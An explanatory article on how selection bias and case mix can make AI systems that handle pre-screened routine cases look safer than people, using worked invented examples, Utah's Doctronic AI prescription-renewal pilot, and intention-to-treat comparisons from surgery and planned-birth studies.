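# Selection bias in evaluating AI systems that handle pre-screened routine cases

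## Why can AI look safer than people when it gets the easier cases?

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for consequential decisions give it only part of the work. A clinic may let software renew prescriptions for patients who have been stable for years and leave everyone else to its doctors. A laboratory may let AI report the tissue samples that look clearly normal. The AI and the people then handle different cases, so the gap between their error rates reflects both how well each performed and how hard their cases were. Statisticians call the distortion caused by the difference in cases selection bias. It can make an AI system look much safer than people even at work that people do better.

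The AI pathway is the route of a case that starts with the AI, including any later handover. A handover is the transfer of a case to a person after the AI has begun on it. The human pathway is the route of a case that a person handles from the start. Eligibility screening is the set of rules that determine whether a case may enter the AI pathway, applied before the AI assesses it. Case mix is the make-up of a group of cases by risk and difficulty. For example, a clinic that sees only young patients on a single medicine has an easier case mix than one that sees everybody.

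### Why routine cases go to the AI first

Starting a new AI system on the easy cases is a reasonable safety choice, because nobody yet knows how it will fail and a failure on a routine case is likely to do less damage. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes criteria for sending each case to the AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who sees the AI's prediction. It applies them to COBIx, a program that classifies biopsies of the large bowel, about 30–40% of which are normal. COBIx could report a biopsy without a pathologist only if it classified the sample as normal with high confidence and the doctor who took the sample had also seen nothing abnormal in the bowel. If the two disagree, a pathologist examines the biopsy. A pathologist also examines biopsies from transplant patients with suspected graft-versus-host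 disease, a condition too rare for COBIx to have learned.

Each of these rules protects patients, but also removes from the AI's share the samples on which a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. Jia and colleagues warn of a similar problem in measuring workload. The cases that the AI reports alone are probably the ones clinicians finish fastest, so cutting cases by a third would probably cut work by less than a third. Error rates can mislead in the same way. The same reasoning also appears outside hospitals' own proposals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals", and Medical Economics (2026) reports that the company behind the software argues for handing over "low-risk, high-volume" tasks so that physicians can attend to complex care.

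Sorting by difficulty distorts the comparison only if cases that are easy for the AI are also easy for people, and there is some evidence that they are. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) compared dermatologists' diagnoses of skin images that were difficult for neural networks with their diagnoses of control images. The dermatologists caught 90% of melanomas and 62.5% of basal cell carcinomas, a more common skin cancer, in the control images, but no basal cell carcinomas in the difficult ones. The pattern was the same in crash records. In *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025), an AI system and two research analysts interpreted data from vehicles' event recorders. The AI and the analysts were right on all 238 simple cases, and the analysts made errors only on the 39 complex ones. If the AI had taken only the simple cases and the analysts only the complex ones, only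 the AI would have had a perfect score, and no one could have told from the scores that the analysts were also perfect on simple cases.

Two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and Jia and colleagues point out that AI and people often err in different ways. An artefact that a radiologist does not notice can cause a program to misread an image. Where errors differ that much, a case that is easy for the AI may be of ordinary difficulty for a person, so sorting cases by the AI's confidence would distort the comparison less. Most eligibility rules sort by the patient's risk instead, which distorts the comparison even when errors differ, because a frail patient on many medicines is more exposed to harm whoever makes the decision.

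### Ten thousand requests

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A service receives 10,000 requests, 7,000 low-risk and 3,000 high-risk. When people handle them all, 0.5% of the low-risk requests and 5% of the high-risk ones lead to harm. The service then gives all the low-risk requests to an AI system, which causes harm in 0.7% of them. People still handle the high-risk requests, and their harm rate stays at 5%. For simplicity, the AI hands none of its cases over to people.

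| Requests | Number | Harm rate with people | Harm rate with the AI | Harmed before delegation | Harmed after delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 7,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 35 | 49 |
| High-risk | 3,000 | 5% | not used | 150 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.85% | – | 185 | 199 |

The AI does worse than the people it replaced on the requests it handles. Harm occurs in 0.7% of these cases, up from 0.5%, so 14 more people come to harm than before. Yet the AI looks seven times safer when the two current records are compared, because harm occurs in 5% of the cases people still handle.

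The comparison would also reveal only a very large increase in harm. The AI would look worse than the people only if its harm rate rose above 5%, ten times the human rate on the same requests. At exactly 5%, the AI would harm 350 people, compared with 35 when humans handled those requests, but the recorded harm rates for the AI and the humans would be equal.

A manager who notices the problem may still be misled by comparing the AI with the human record from before it arrived, when people handled everything. That harm rate is 185 in 10,000, or 1.85%. It is a better baseline than 5% because it includes low-risk requests, but three in ten of the requests behind it were high-risk, and none of the AI's are. Against 1.85%, the AI still looks more than two and a half times safer, and its true harm rate could be 3.7 times the human rate on low-risk requests before the two figures matched.

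Meanwhile, people go from causing harm in 1.85% of the requests they handle before delegation to 5% afterwards. The rate rises only because they no longer handle the easy cases, not because they have become less careful. A reader who knows only these two figures could conclude that staff have become worse at the work, and might take that as a reason to delegate more.

English eye surgery is a real example of this sorting, with private clinics in the place of the AI. Stringer, Grigoroglou and colleagues (2026), in *Public service and private profit*, found that independent providers' share of cataract operations funded by the National Health Service (NHS) rose from 22% in 2018/19 to 57% in 2023/24. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists, the eye surgeons' professional body, had complained in *Three Steps to sustainable patient care* (2021) that routine cataracts often went to the independent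 sector, leaving NHS hospitals with the more complex ones. The College was arguing about the training of young surgeons and gave no measurements. If it is right, complication rates at NHS hospitals should have risen over those years even if every surgeon operated as before.

### Splitting the gap in two

A small piece of algebra separates the AI's effect from the difference in cases. It rests on the idea of a counterfactual outcome: what would have happened to the same case had the other pathway handled it. Each request has two possible outcomes. Call Y1 the outcome if the AI pathway handles it and Y0 the outcome if the human pathway does, and count harm as 1 and no harm as 0, so that an average is a harm rate. E[Y0 | AI] then stands for the harm rate that people would have had on the requests that went to the AI. Take the observed gap between the two records, subtract that quantity and add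 it back:

E[Y1 | AI] − E[Y0 | human] = (E[Y1 | AI] − E[Y0 | AI]) + (E[Y0 | AI] − E[Y0 | human])

The first bracket is the effect of the AI on the cases it handled. The second is the difference in case mix: how the two groups would have differed if people had handled both. In the example the rates are 0.7%, 5% and 0.5%, which gives, in percentage points,

−4.3 = +0.2 − 4.5

The AI does slightly more harm (+0.2), but its cases are much safer to begin with (−4.5), so the total (−4.3) makes it look much safer than people. Replacing the 5% with the old all-case rate of 1.85% gives −1.15 = +0.2 − 1.35. The case-mix term is smaller, but it is still nearly seven times the size of the effect we want to measure, the harm the AI adds, which remains +0.2.

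This identity is standard. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the economists Angrist and Pischke, calls the second bracket selection bias. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that random assignment makes that bracket zero on average, and that without it the bias has no general upper limit if the outcome has none. Harm rates must lie between 0 and 100%, which limits the bias here, but that limit is too loose to help much when real harm rates are a few per cent or less.

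Real services have no record of E[Y0 | AI], because people did not handle the AI's cases. The example includes it only because its numbers are invented. In practice, evaluators have to estimate what people would have done with those cases from other evidence. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to systems that divide cases between a model and a human expert. It points out that developers can often run the model in the background on the cases that went to people and compare the two answers, but have no expert opinion on the cases the model decided. Evaluators need that missing information to judge whether the AI should have been given its cases.

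The split also depends on which group's outcomes serve as the baseline, as *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) shows for wage gaps between groups. Suppose the AI would have caused harm in 8% of the high-risk requests. With the AI's results as the baseline, the same gap of −4.3 splits into +3.0 for the extra harm if the AI took over the people's cases and −7.3 for case mix. Both splits are correct, but the +0.2 is relevant to whether the AI should keep the requests it has, and the +3.0 to whether it should get the others.

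### What makes a feature a confounder

A confounder is a feature of cases that affects both which pathway they take and how they turn out. The example has only one, the risk level, but real cases have many, such as age, other illnesses, the number of medicines, and how long a patient has been stable. According to *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses*, a confounder must be associated with the outcome, be unevenly distributed between the groups, and not be a result of the treatment. The last condition is easy to overlook. A hospital stay before the renewal request can be a confounder, but a stay after the AI has approved the renewal may be a harm that the comparison is meant to count. If so, adjusting for it will remove that harm from the results.

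How much of a raw gap comes from confounders varies between services, and surgery again gives an example. From 2003 England contracted independent treatment centres to do low-risk operations. *Case-mix & patients' reports of outcome in Independent Sector Treatment Centres* (Browne, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) compared 769 of the centres' patients with 1,895 patients of NHS providers. Among hip replacement patients, 14.9% of those at the centres described their health as poor or fair before the operation, against 21.5% of those at NHS providers. Six months afterwards, the centres' hip patients scored 0.82 on a quality-of-life scale from 0 to 1, and the NHS providers' patients scored 0.72. Adjusting for the patients' condition before surgery reduced this gap from 0.10 to 0.06. For knee replacements, the adjustment reduced the gap from 0.06 to 0.03, which was too small to distinguish from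 chance.

So case mix accounted for a good part of the advantage, but not all of it. The rest could be better care or case mix that the questionnaires missed, and Browne and colleagues concede that their adjustment predicted outcomes poorly. A much bigger study had the same problem. In *Outcomes for surgical procedures funded by the English health service*, Crothers, Liaqat and colleagues (2021) drew on 3.7 million operations and matched patients of independent hospitals with NHS patients who had similar records. Emergency readmission within 28 days was still lower at the independent hospitals, 3.3% against 5.0%. Crothers and colleagues could not rule out differences that hospital records do not capture, but they also offered a plausible explanation based on skill, which is that independent hospitals usually allow only registered specialists to operate, while trainees do a good deal of NHS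 surgery.

When an AI system gets easier cases than people do, the raw gap between their results can't show which is safer. The AI may well turn out to be better when both are compared on cases of similar difficulty.

### When the AI gets the harder cases

The bias can also make AI look more dangerous than people. Suppose the service in the example gives the AI the 3,000 high-risk requests instead, and the AI causes harm in 4% of them, where people caused harm in 5%. People still handle the low-risk requests and cause harm in 0.5% of them. The AI's harm rate is now eight times the staff's, yet the number of requests that end in harm has fallen from 185 to 155. The gap of 3.5 percentage points is the sum of −1.0 because the AI does better than people on the same requests and +4.5 because its requests are riskier. A hospital that used software only on the scans its radiologists disagreed about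 would face the same bias, and might drop a useful tool because of its record.

*The Experimental Ideal* gives the classic example, from a 2005 American health survey in which people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for everyone else. This is probably because ill people go to hospital, rather than because hospitals make people ill. The patients may still be better off than if they had stayed at home.

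Drug researchers call this problem confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for giving a treatment is connected with the outcome. Doctors tend to choose COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkiller, for patients who are prone to stomach bleeding. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the drug can then appear to cause the bleeding, because those patients bleed more often anyway. A variant called channelling is closer to the usual AI case. According to *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies*, doctors often give a newer therapy to the patients who are more likely to benefit from it, which makes that therapy look better than it is.

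Researchers have called confounding by indication "intractable". *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* explains that the choice of treatment depends on a professional's unrecorded judgment of the prognosis. An evaluator of AI may be better placed than a drug researcher, because eligibility rules for software have to be explicit enough for a computer to apply, and the basis for much of the selection is therefore recorded. This advantage shrinks wherever staff or patients also influence who uses the AI pathway.

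The spectrum effect is a related idea in diagnostic testing, though it compares one test across different groups of patients rather than two ways of handling cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed among people at higher risk will typically miss a larger share of cases when doctors use it among people at lower risk, and raise fewer false alarms among the healthy. Tuberculosis studies, for example, often recruit people who come to a clinic with symptoms. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* cautions that the tests might detect a much smaller share of cases in community screening, where fewer people have symptoms. Results from either group can be accurate for that group. Likewise, the AI's 0.7% is a sound figure for low-risk requests, but high-risk requests would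 need a separate measurement.

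## At which steps were cases selected in Utah's AI prescription pilot?

Since the winter of 2025–26, Utah residents have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, to renew their prescriptions. The state has waived some of its licensing rules for twelve months so that the company can test the system. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes how requests are processed in enough detail to show where patients drop out. Most of the steps leave the AI with safer cases than a doctor's office would see, but one or two may leave it with riskier ones.

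### Before the AI assesses a request

Patients first select themselves. They have to hear of the service, open an account on a website and accept that an AI will handle the request. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that at the launch they also had to confirm that they were in Utah and pay $4 a renewal. People who are comfortable with these steps are probably younger and healthier than the average patient on a long-term medicine. But the service also appeals to people who have no doctor to ask. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults lack a primary care provider, and lists them among the patients the pilot is most likely to help. They may have gone years without a blood pressure or kidney check, so they could be at more risk than their prescriptions suggest. The memorandum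 refers to "an unknown self-selection bias in users", and the direction of that bias is hard to guess.

The patient then proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. Software reads the name, the drug and the dose. If it cannot match them to the patient, it shows an apology and an email address for technical support, but never hands the case over to a doctor. The people who fail here probably include some who have mixed up their medicines, which is itself a risk. An evaluator who counts only renewals and handovers will miss them.

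Next, Doctronic queries Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the request goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. This step excludes patients whose treatment has changed recently, who are more likely than others to be unstable or to take the wrong dose, but it misses patients whose condition has changed without a new prescription. According to the memorandum, a hospital may have told a patient to stop a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data. The data may also lack laboratory results, new diagnoses and reactions to a single dose.

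Doctronic may renew only the drugs on an agreed list, or formulary, of about 190. The list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as strong opioids. Co-founder Matt Pavelle called leaving out injectables a deliberate safety decision in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Because insulin is injected, the AI renews only tablets for diabetes, and the patients who use it for these renewals probably have less advanced disease, on average, than other people with diabetes.

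The memorandum also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is only partly true. The list omits warfarin, lithium and methotrexate, which all require regular blood tests, but includes metformin and the diuretic chlorthalidone. The memorandum itself calls kidney tests relevant to metformin and proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone. The listed drugs range from vitamin E and melatonin to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, so any overall harm rate will depend heavily on which drugs patients request. The list restricts which drugs are eligible but not which patients, so someone with heart failure and eight other medicines can still request a listed drug.

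The list has also changed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, have been removed. Under a proposal in the memorandum, the AI would also ask patients on apixaban and two similar drugs about bleeding before each renewal, and these patients would see a doctor after about 90 days. Such changes are sensible, but they make the AI's later cases safer than its earlier ones, so a falling harm rate over the year would not by itself show that the software had improved.

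Finally, the AI may only extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug or change a dose, and patients may have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician. These limits exclude the first weeks on a new medicine, when side effects and dosing mistakes are more likely, so nearly everyone the AI assesses has already taken the drug and tolerated it well enough to want to continue.

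### When the AI selects its own cases

A request that passes these checks moves on to the AI's medical assessment. The AI confirms the drug and the reason for it, then asks whether the drug is working and whether the patient has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It checks for interactions with other medicines and asks about recent illness and laboratory tests. Then it either recommends the renewal or hands the case to a doctor. The agreement requires the AI to hand over any case that falls outside clinical guidelines, looks too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the medicine.

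Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician. A patient who asks for a doctor may have a worry that the AI's questions did not cover, and a pharmacist who refers a renewal has probably noticed something wrong. These handovers therefore tend to remove riskier cases from the renewals that the AI completes alone.

Selection by the AI needs different treatment from the earlier selection. The earlier rules mostly use facts that exist for other patients too, such as the drug, the dose and the date of the last change. An evaluator could apply the same rules to requests that doctors handled to find similar cases, apart from the patients' own choice to use the service. The AI's decisions depend on a conversation that the doctors' patients never had, so nobody can tell from an ordinary medical record which of those patients the AI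 would have kept.

Suppose that 1,000 requests pass the screening, and that the AI keeps 720 and hands over 280, the proportions Utah reported for the first five months. Suppose also that doctors would cause harm in 0.5% of the first group and 2% of the second (these rates are invented). Doctors handling all 1,000 would then cause harm in 0.92% of them. If the AI did exactly as well as the doctors on the 720 it kept, its harm rate would be 0.5%, and it would seem to cut harm by almost half. Counting the handed-over cases as part of the AI pathway corrects this, though someone must then decide who is responsible for harm in them.

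### Agreement with doctors in the first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first phase, in which a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed in 91% of these. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI handed over the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors considered 69% of these handovers appropriate and 31% too cautious.

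Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the AI had recommended only 100 renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. For 1,000 cases, the published percentages would give the following counts.

| AI's decision | Cases | First reviewer agreed | First reviewer disagreed |
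|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Hand over to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 |
| All | 1,000 | 848 | 152 |

Across both kinds of decision, the first reviewer agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. The state told the Medical Licensing Board, which advises it on doctors' licences, that the system was generally overcautious. These figures support that, but only by a modest margin. Doctors thought 87 handovers were unnecessary, and they were not ready to approve 65 renewals.

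A higher figure, 97%, is the share of renewals that either of two doctors found appropriate. When the first doctor did not approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it, and agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of these cases. No second doctor is reported to have rechecked the renewals that the first had approved, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

A system could pass or fail depending on which of the two figures is used. Utah has separate pilots in which other companies' AI systems diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, those systems must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time before the checks on them can loosen. Doctronic's renewals would fail that test at 91% and pass at 97%.

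Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, judging each one on the information that the AI had gathered. Their employment gives them a reason to be lenient, though nothing published shows that they were. Their limited information is a more serious problem. If the AI failed to ask about a fainting spell, or the patient forgot to mention one, the reviewer would not know about it either and would probably agree with the AI. In May, Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the Utah Medical Board, warned that patients may leave out parts of their history, intentionally or not (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

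Even so, the first phase provides doctors' opinions on the AI's own cases, which evaluators usually lack. Evaluators could learn more by asking some doctors to assess the patients from scratch, with their full medical records and without the AI's recommendation. The current reviews show whether a doctor would accept the AI's work, but not what the same doctor would have found by handling the request from the start.

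*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. In the published results, however, the second doctors saw only disputed cases, and they agreed with the first doctor in about a third of them. These were presumably the hardest cases to judge, so they don't show how often two doctors would agree on an ordinary renewal. For the comparison to be reassuring, two doctors would have to independently review a random set of cases.

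### When doctors stop checking every renewal

Accounts of the pilot differ on how long this full review lasts. The signed agreement requires it for the first 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The state has since adopted a similar rule. According to its published answers, the old threshold was 250 prescriptions in total and the new one is 250 in each medication group. The Office must still approve each move to the second phase.

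The new rule is an improvement because it limits how far results on safe drugs can count toward approval for risky ones. Under a single total, the AI might have qualified to renew blood thinners without a doctor's review after 250 requests for allergy tablets and cholesterol pills. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so if the medication groups match them, doctors would review 2,250 prescriptions in all. Easy cases can still dominate within a class. For example, aspirin and apixaban share a class, and most of its 250 prescriptions could be for aspirin.

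Counting prescriptions instead of patients also changes the sample. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. Older patients with several illnesses would then count more than once, which could make the sample riskier than one that counted each patient once.

Sources also disagree about the second phase. Fierce Healthcare and HLTH (2026), a health-technology outlet, both describe a review of 10% of cases. Under the agreement, doctors must review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but after the prescription has gone out. The review shrinks to a monthly sample of 5–10% only in the third phase. The state's April letter to the Board, Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*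 (2026), likewise places random sampling in the third phase and requires a clinician's review soon after each prescription in the second. A 10% sample in the second phase would leave about 900 of those 1,000 patients' renewals without any doctor's review.

### What the benchmarks measure

The agreement names seven benchmarks and introduces them in stages. In the first phase they are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without changes, the share of its decisions that doctors agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. The third adds patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of them.

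None of the seven benchmarks measures what happens to the patient afterwards. If the AI renewed a man's blood thinner, a doctor agreed, the pharmacy received the prescription within minutes, nobody asked for a handover, and he gave top marks in a satisfaction survey that day, his case would count as a success on every benchmark. It would still count as one if he had a serious bleed three weeks later.

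Elsewhere, the agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", and the third phase includes a yearly review of clinical outcomes. But the company will not learn of most hospital admissions unless it looks for them. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to it, and that most measures of benefit would have to wait for later phases. The absence of reports is mildly encouraging, but it is little evidence of what the AI would do alone, because it comes from a small group of stable patients whose renewals a doctor also checked.

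The benchmarks also lack a human comparison group, although the memorandum describes three candidates: covering clinicians who work through queues of renewal requests with little individual review, telehealth doctors who have never met the patient, and pharmacists who may give an emergency refill based on dispensing history alone. It uses these examples to argue that the state should not demand more information from the AI than ordinary services have. This is a reasonable point about fairness, but the memorandum compares only how much each service knows about its patients and gives no figures for how often those patients come to harm. It also concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors can see the patient, which the AI cannot, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's focus.

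Without such a group, the pilot cannot support the claim by Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor" (Becker's Hospital Review).

### The 500 urgent-care cases

Before the pilot began, the main evidence in its favour was Doctronic's own study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, whose authors include both of the company's founders. It compared Doctronic's AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. According to the company's proposal in the agreement, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. Medical Economics reports that state officials said the analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead.

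Urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. An urgent care patient has a new complaint, such as a sore throat or a rash, and the clinician has to diagnose it and decide what to do. A renewal concerns a known illness and an existing drug, and the danger is that something has changed since the last prescription, such as the patient's kidney function or another medicine. A conversation may not reveal such changes, so a system could be very good at urgent care and still miss them.

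In the urgent-care study, treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases but diagnoses in only 81%, so many plans must have matched despite different diagnoses. This may be harmless, since several minor infections call for the same rest and fluids, but it suggests that agreement on treatment was fairly easy to reach. The 99.2% figure was also a poor forecast of agreement on actual renewals, where reviewers could ask for more information and first-review agreement was 91%. The two rates measure different things, so the drop does not mean that the AI got worse.

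### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office and recommended that it suspend the pilot immediately. The Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

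If the Board is right, nobody can know that a renewal is routine until someone has assessed the patient, and the skill lies in spotting cases that only look routine. The screening before the AI's assessment cannot spot them because it relies on drug names and dispensing records. Much would then depend on whether the AI asks questions that reveal a problem, and on which cases it hands over. However, the memorandum's account of renewal queues suggests that many doctors don't make the full assessment the Board describes either.

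The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. It pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, that the AI could not prescribe controlled substances or change treatment, and that unclear cases went to a doctor. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not show whether the AI will be safe once doctors review its renewals only after they are issued. On 21 May the Board unanimously ratified its letter, which 11 of its 14 members had signed, and voted to hold a joint meeting with the Office. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the Board in June to share its own concern and ask the Board to press for strong safeguards.

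In early July, doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state has started an independent review of the reported data, which could give the first agreement figures from outside the company. The twelve-month pilot ends in October 2026 unless the Office extends it.

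## Who is charged with harm in cases the AI hands to a person?

Suppose a patient asks an AI system to renew a prescription and mentions feeling dizzy, and the AI hands the request to a doctor. If the patient later comes to harm, an evaluator must decide where to count that harm. One method counts each case under whoever finished it, here the doctor. The other counts it under the pathway in which it started, so this case stays with the AI pathway. Clinical researchers call the second method intention-to-treat analysis, because it groups patients by the treatment they were meant to have.

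### One set of cases, two results

In an invented example, 10,000 eligible requests start with the AI. It keeps 7,200 and hands over 2,800, the same proportions as in Utah's first five months. Doctors handle another 10,000 requests of the same kind from the start. The example ignores random variation.

| Requests | Number | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the AI | 7,200 | 36 | 0.5% |
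| Handed over to doctors | 2,800 | 84 | 3.0% |
| Whole AI pathway | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Human pathway | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

The AI's harm rate is 0.5%, half the doctors' 1.0%, when each case is counted under whoever finished it. The AI's rate rises to 1.2% when each case is counted under the pathway where it started, which means 20 more people come to harm than if doctors had handled everything. The AI looks even better on the first count if the evaluator also adds the handed-over cases to the doctors' record, because the doctors then have 184 harms in 12,800 cases, or 1.4%, almost three times the AI's rate.

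Counting harm against whoever finishes the case also rewards the company for handing over cases that are already going wrong. For example, a new rule might send a case to a doctor whenever a patient reports a bad reaction to a renewed drug. If the rule moves 100 of the AI's 7,200 cases, and 18 of those end in harm that the doctor is too late to prevent, the AI's harm rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.25%. The same 120 people are still harmed, so the lower rate is not evidence that anyone is safer. The rule may still be a good one, since a doctor should see these patients, and the company may not have been thinking about its score.

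Real improvements may not show up in the same figures. If the AI handed over its difficult cases sooner and the harms among them fell from 84 to 54, the harm rate for the whole pathway would be 0.9%, lower than the doctors' rate. The finisher count would still give the AI a rate of 0.5%.

### Why trials count patients where they started

Researchers who run randomised trials met this problem when patients dropped out of their assigned treatment or switched to another. *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* (McCoy, 2017) illustrates it with an imaginary trial of a useless heart operation. Of 200 patients, 100 are assigned to medicines plus surgery after a six-week wait, and 100 to medicines alone. In each group, 15 patients die within three weeks and another 15 die later in the year. If the researchers count only the 85 surgical patients who lived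 long enough to have the operation, their death rate is 18%, against 30% in the other group, and surgery seems to cut deaths by 41%. Counting all 100 patients in each group gives the correct result, a 30% death rate in both.

*What every urologist should know about surgical trials Part I* describes a closer parallel to a handover. A surgeon begins the procedure that the trial assigned, the patient becomes unstable, and the surgeon switches to a quicker one. That patient was probably frailer than the others from the start, but nobody knew it until the operation was under way. Counting the patient in the second procedure's group would make the first procedure look safer and the second more dangerous. Similarly, an AI that hands over a patient after hearing about chest pain has discovered a risk that was already there when the request arrived.

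Adjusting for the difference afterwards is hard because, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, researchers typically have no measurements of the confounders. McCoy describes a trial of a lipid-lowering drug in men who had had a heart attack. Those who did not take their pills as instructed were more likely to die than those who did, even among the men given placebos. Whatever led men not to take their pills, or accompanied this behaviour, was a sign of higher risk.

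ICH, the international body that writes guidelines for drug trials, connects intention-to-treat with the effect of a "treatment policy". The idea fits AI services well, because a clinic that introduces one adopts a policy of letting the AI start every eligible case and hand those it cannot manage to a person, and these handovers are part of the policy.

In a trial, intention-to-treat counting preserves the balance that random assignment creates, but most AI services don't assign patients at random. Counting their patients by starting pathway still stops handovers from adding a new bias, but it doesn't remove any differences between the patients who enter the two pathways.

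### Births planned at home and in hospital

Maternity care also has routine cases and handovers. Midwives in England care for women with low-risk pregnancies at home or in midwife-led units. If complications occur, they transfer the women to an obstetric unit, which is a hospital ward with specialist doctors. *Perinatal and maternal outcomes by planned place of birth for healthy women* (Birthplace in England Collaborative Group, 2011) followed 64,538 low-risk women who gave birth between 2008 and 2010, and grouped them by where they planned to give birth at the start of care in labour. A woman whom a midwife had attended at home, even briefly, stayed in the home group if she gave birth in hospital.

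The study recorded harm if the baby died during labour or soon afterwards, or had one of several serious problems linked to labour, such as a brain disorder or a broken collarbone. It recorded harm in 250 births, or 4.3 per 1,000 after weighting for how the study sampled its units.

| Planned place of birth | First births: harms per 1,000 | First births: transferred | Later births: harms per 1,000 | Later births: transferred |
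|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 9.3 | 45% | 2.3 | 12% |
| Separate midwifery unit | 4.5 | 36% | 2.7 | 9% |
| Midwifery unit on a hospital site | 4.7 | 40% | 2.4 | 13% |
| Obstetric unit | 5.3 | – | 3.3 | – |

For women who had given birth before, the odds of harm to the baby did not differ between the four settings by more than chance could explain. For first births, the same was true of the two kinds of midwifery unit compared with obstetric units. But the odds of harm in planned home births were 1.75 times those in obstetric units (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.86), after adjustment for age, weight, deprivation and other features.

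Counting births by where they actually happened could easily have hidden this. Of the 4,568 first-time mothers who planned a home birth, 1,605 transferred before the baby was born. Their births, and any harm to their babies, would have been counted under hospital births, leaving mostly the labours that went well in the home birth figures.

Oregon's birth records show how large the effect can be. Since 2012, the state has recorded on birth certificates whether women who gave birth in hospital had planned, when labour began, to give birth at home or in a birth centre. *Planned Community Birth and Birth Outcomes* (Granger Howard, Phibbs and colleagues, 2026) used these records to study 348,641 births. About 15% of the 16,328 women who had planned to give birth elsewhere transferred to hospital.

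Seven babies were stillborn among the 13,926 births that took place outside hospital as planned, a rate of 0.5 per 1,000. Another 14 were stillborn among the 2,402 births that were planned outside hospital but transferred to one. Counting those transfers as hospital births gives hospitals a rate of 1.0 per 1,000 and makes birth at home or in a birth centre look twice as safe. When births are grouped by where they were planned, the rates are 1.3 per 1,000 outside hospital and 1.0 in hospital. That difference is small enough to be chance, and Granger Howard and colleagues found no clear difference after adjusting for the mothers' characteristics.

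All seven infants who died in their first year after a planned birth outside hospital were among the transfers, so a count by actual place of birth would have shown no deaths among births outside hospital. Even with those seven included, the death rate was lower for planned births outside hospital than for planned hospital births, at 0.4 per 1,000 against 1.5. This is probably in part because more of the women who planned hospital births had conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

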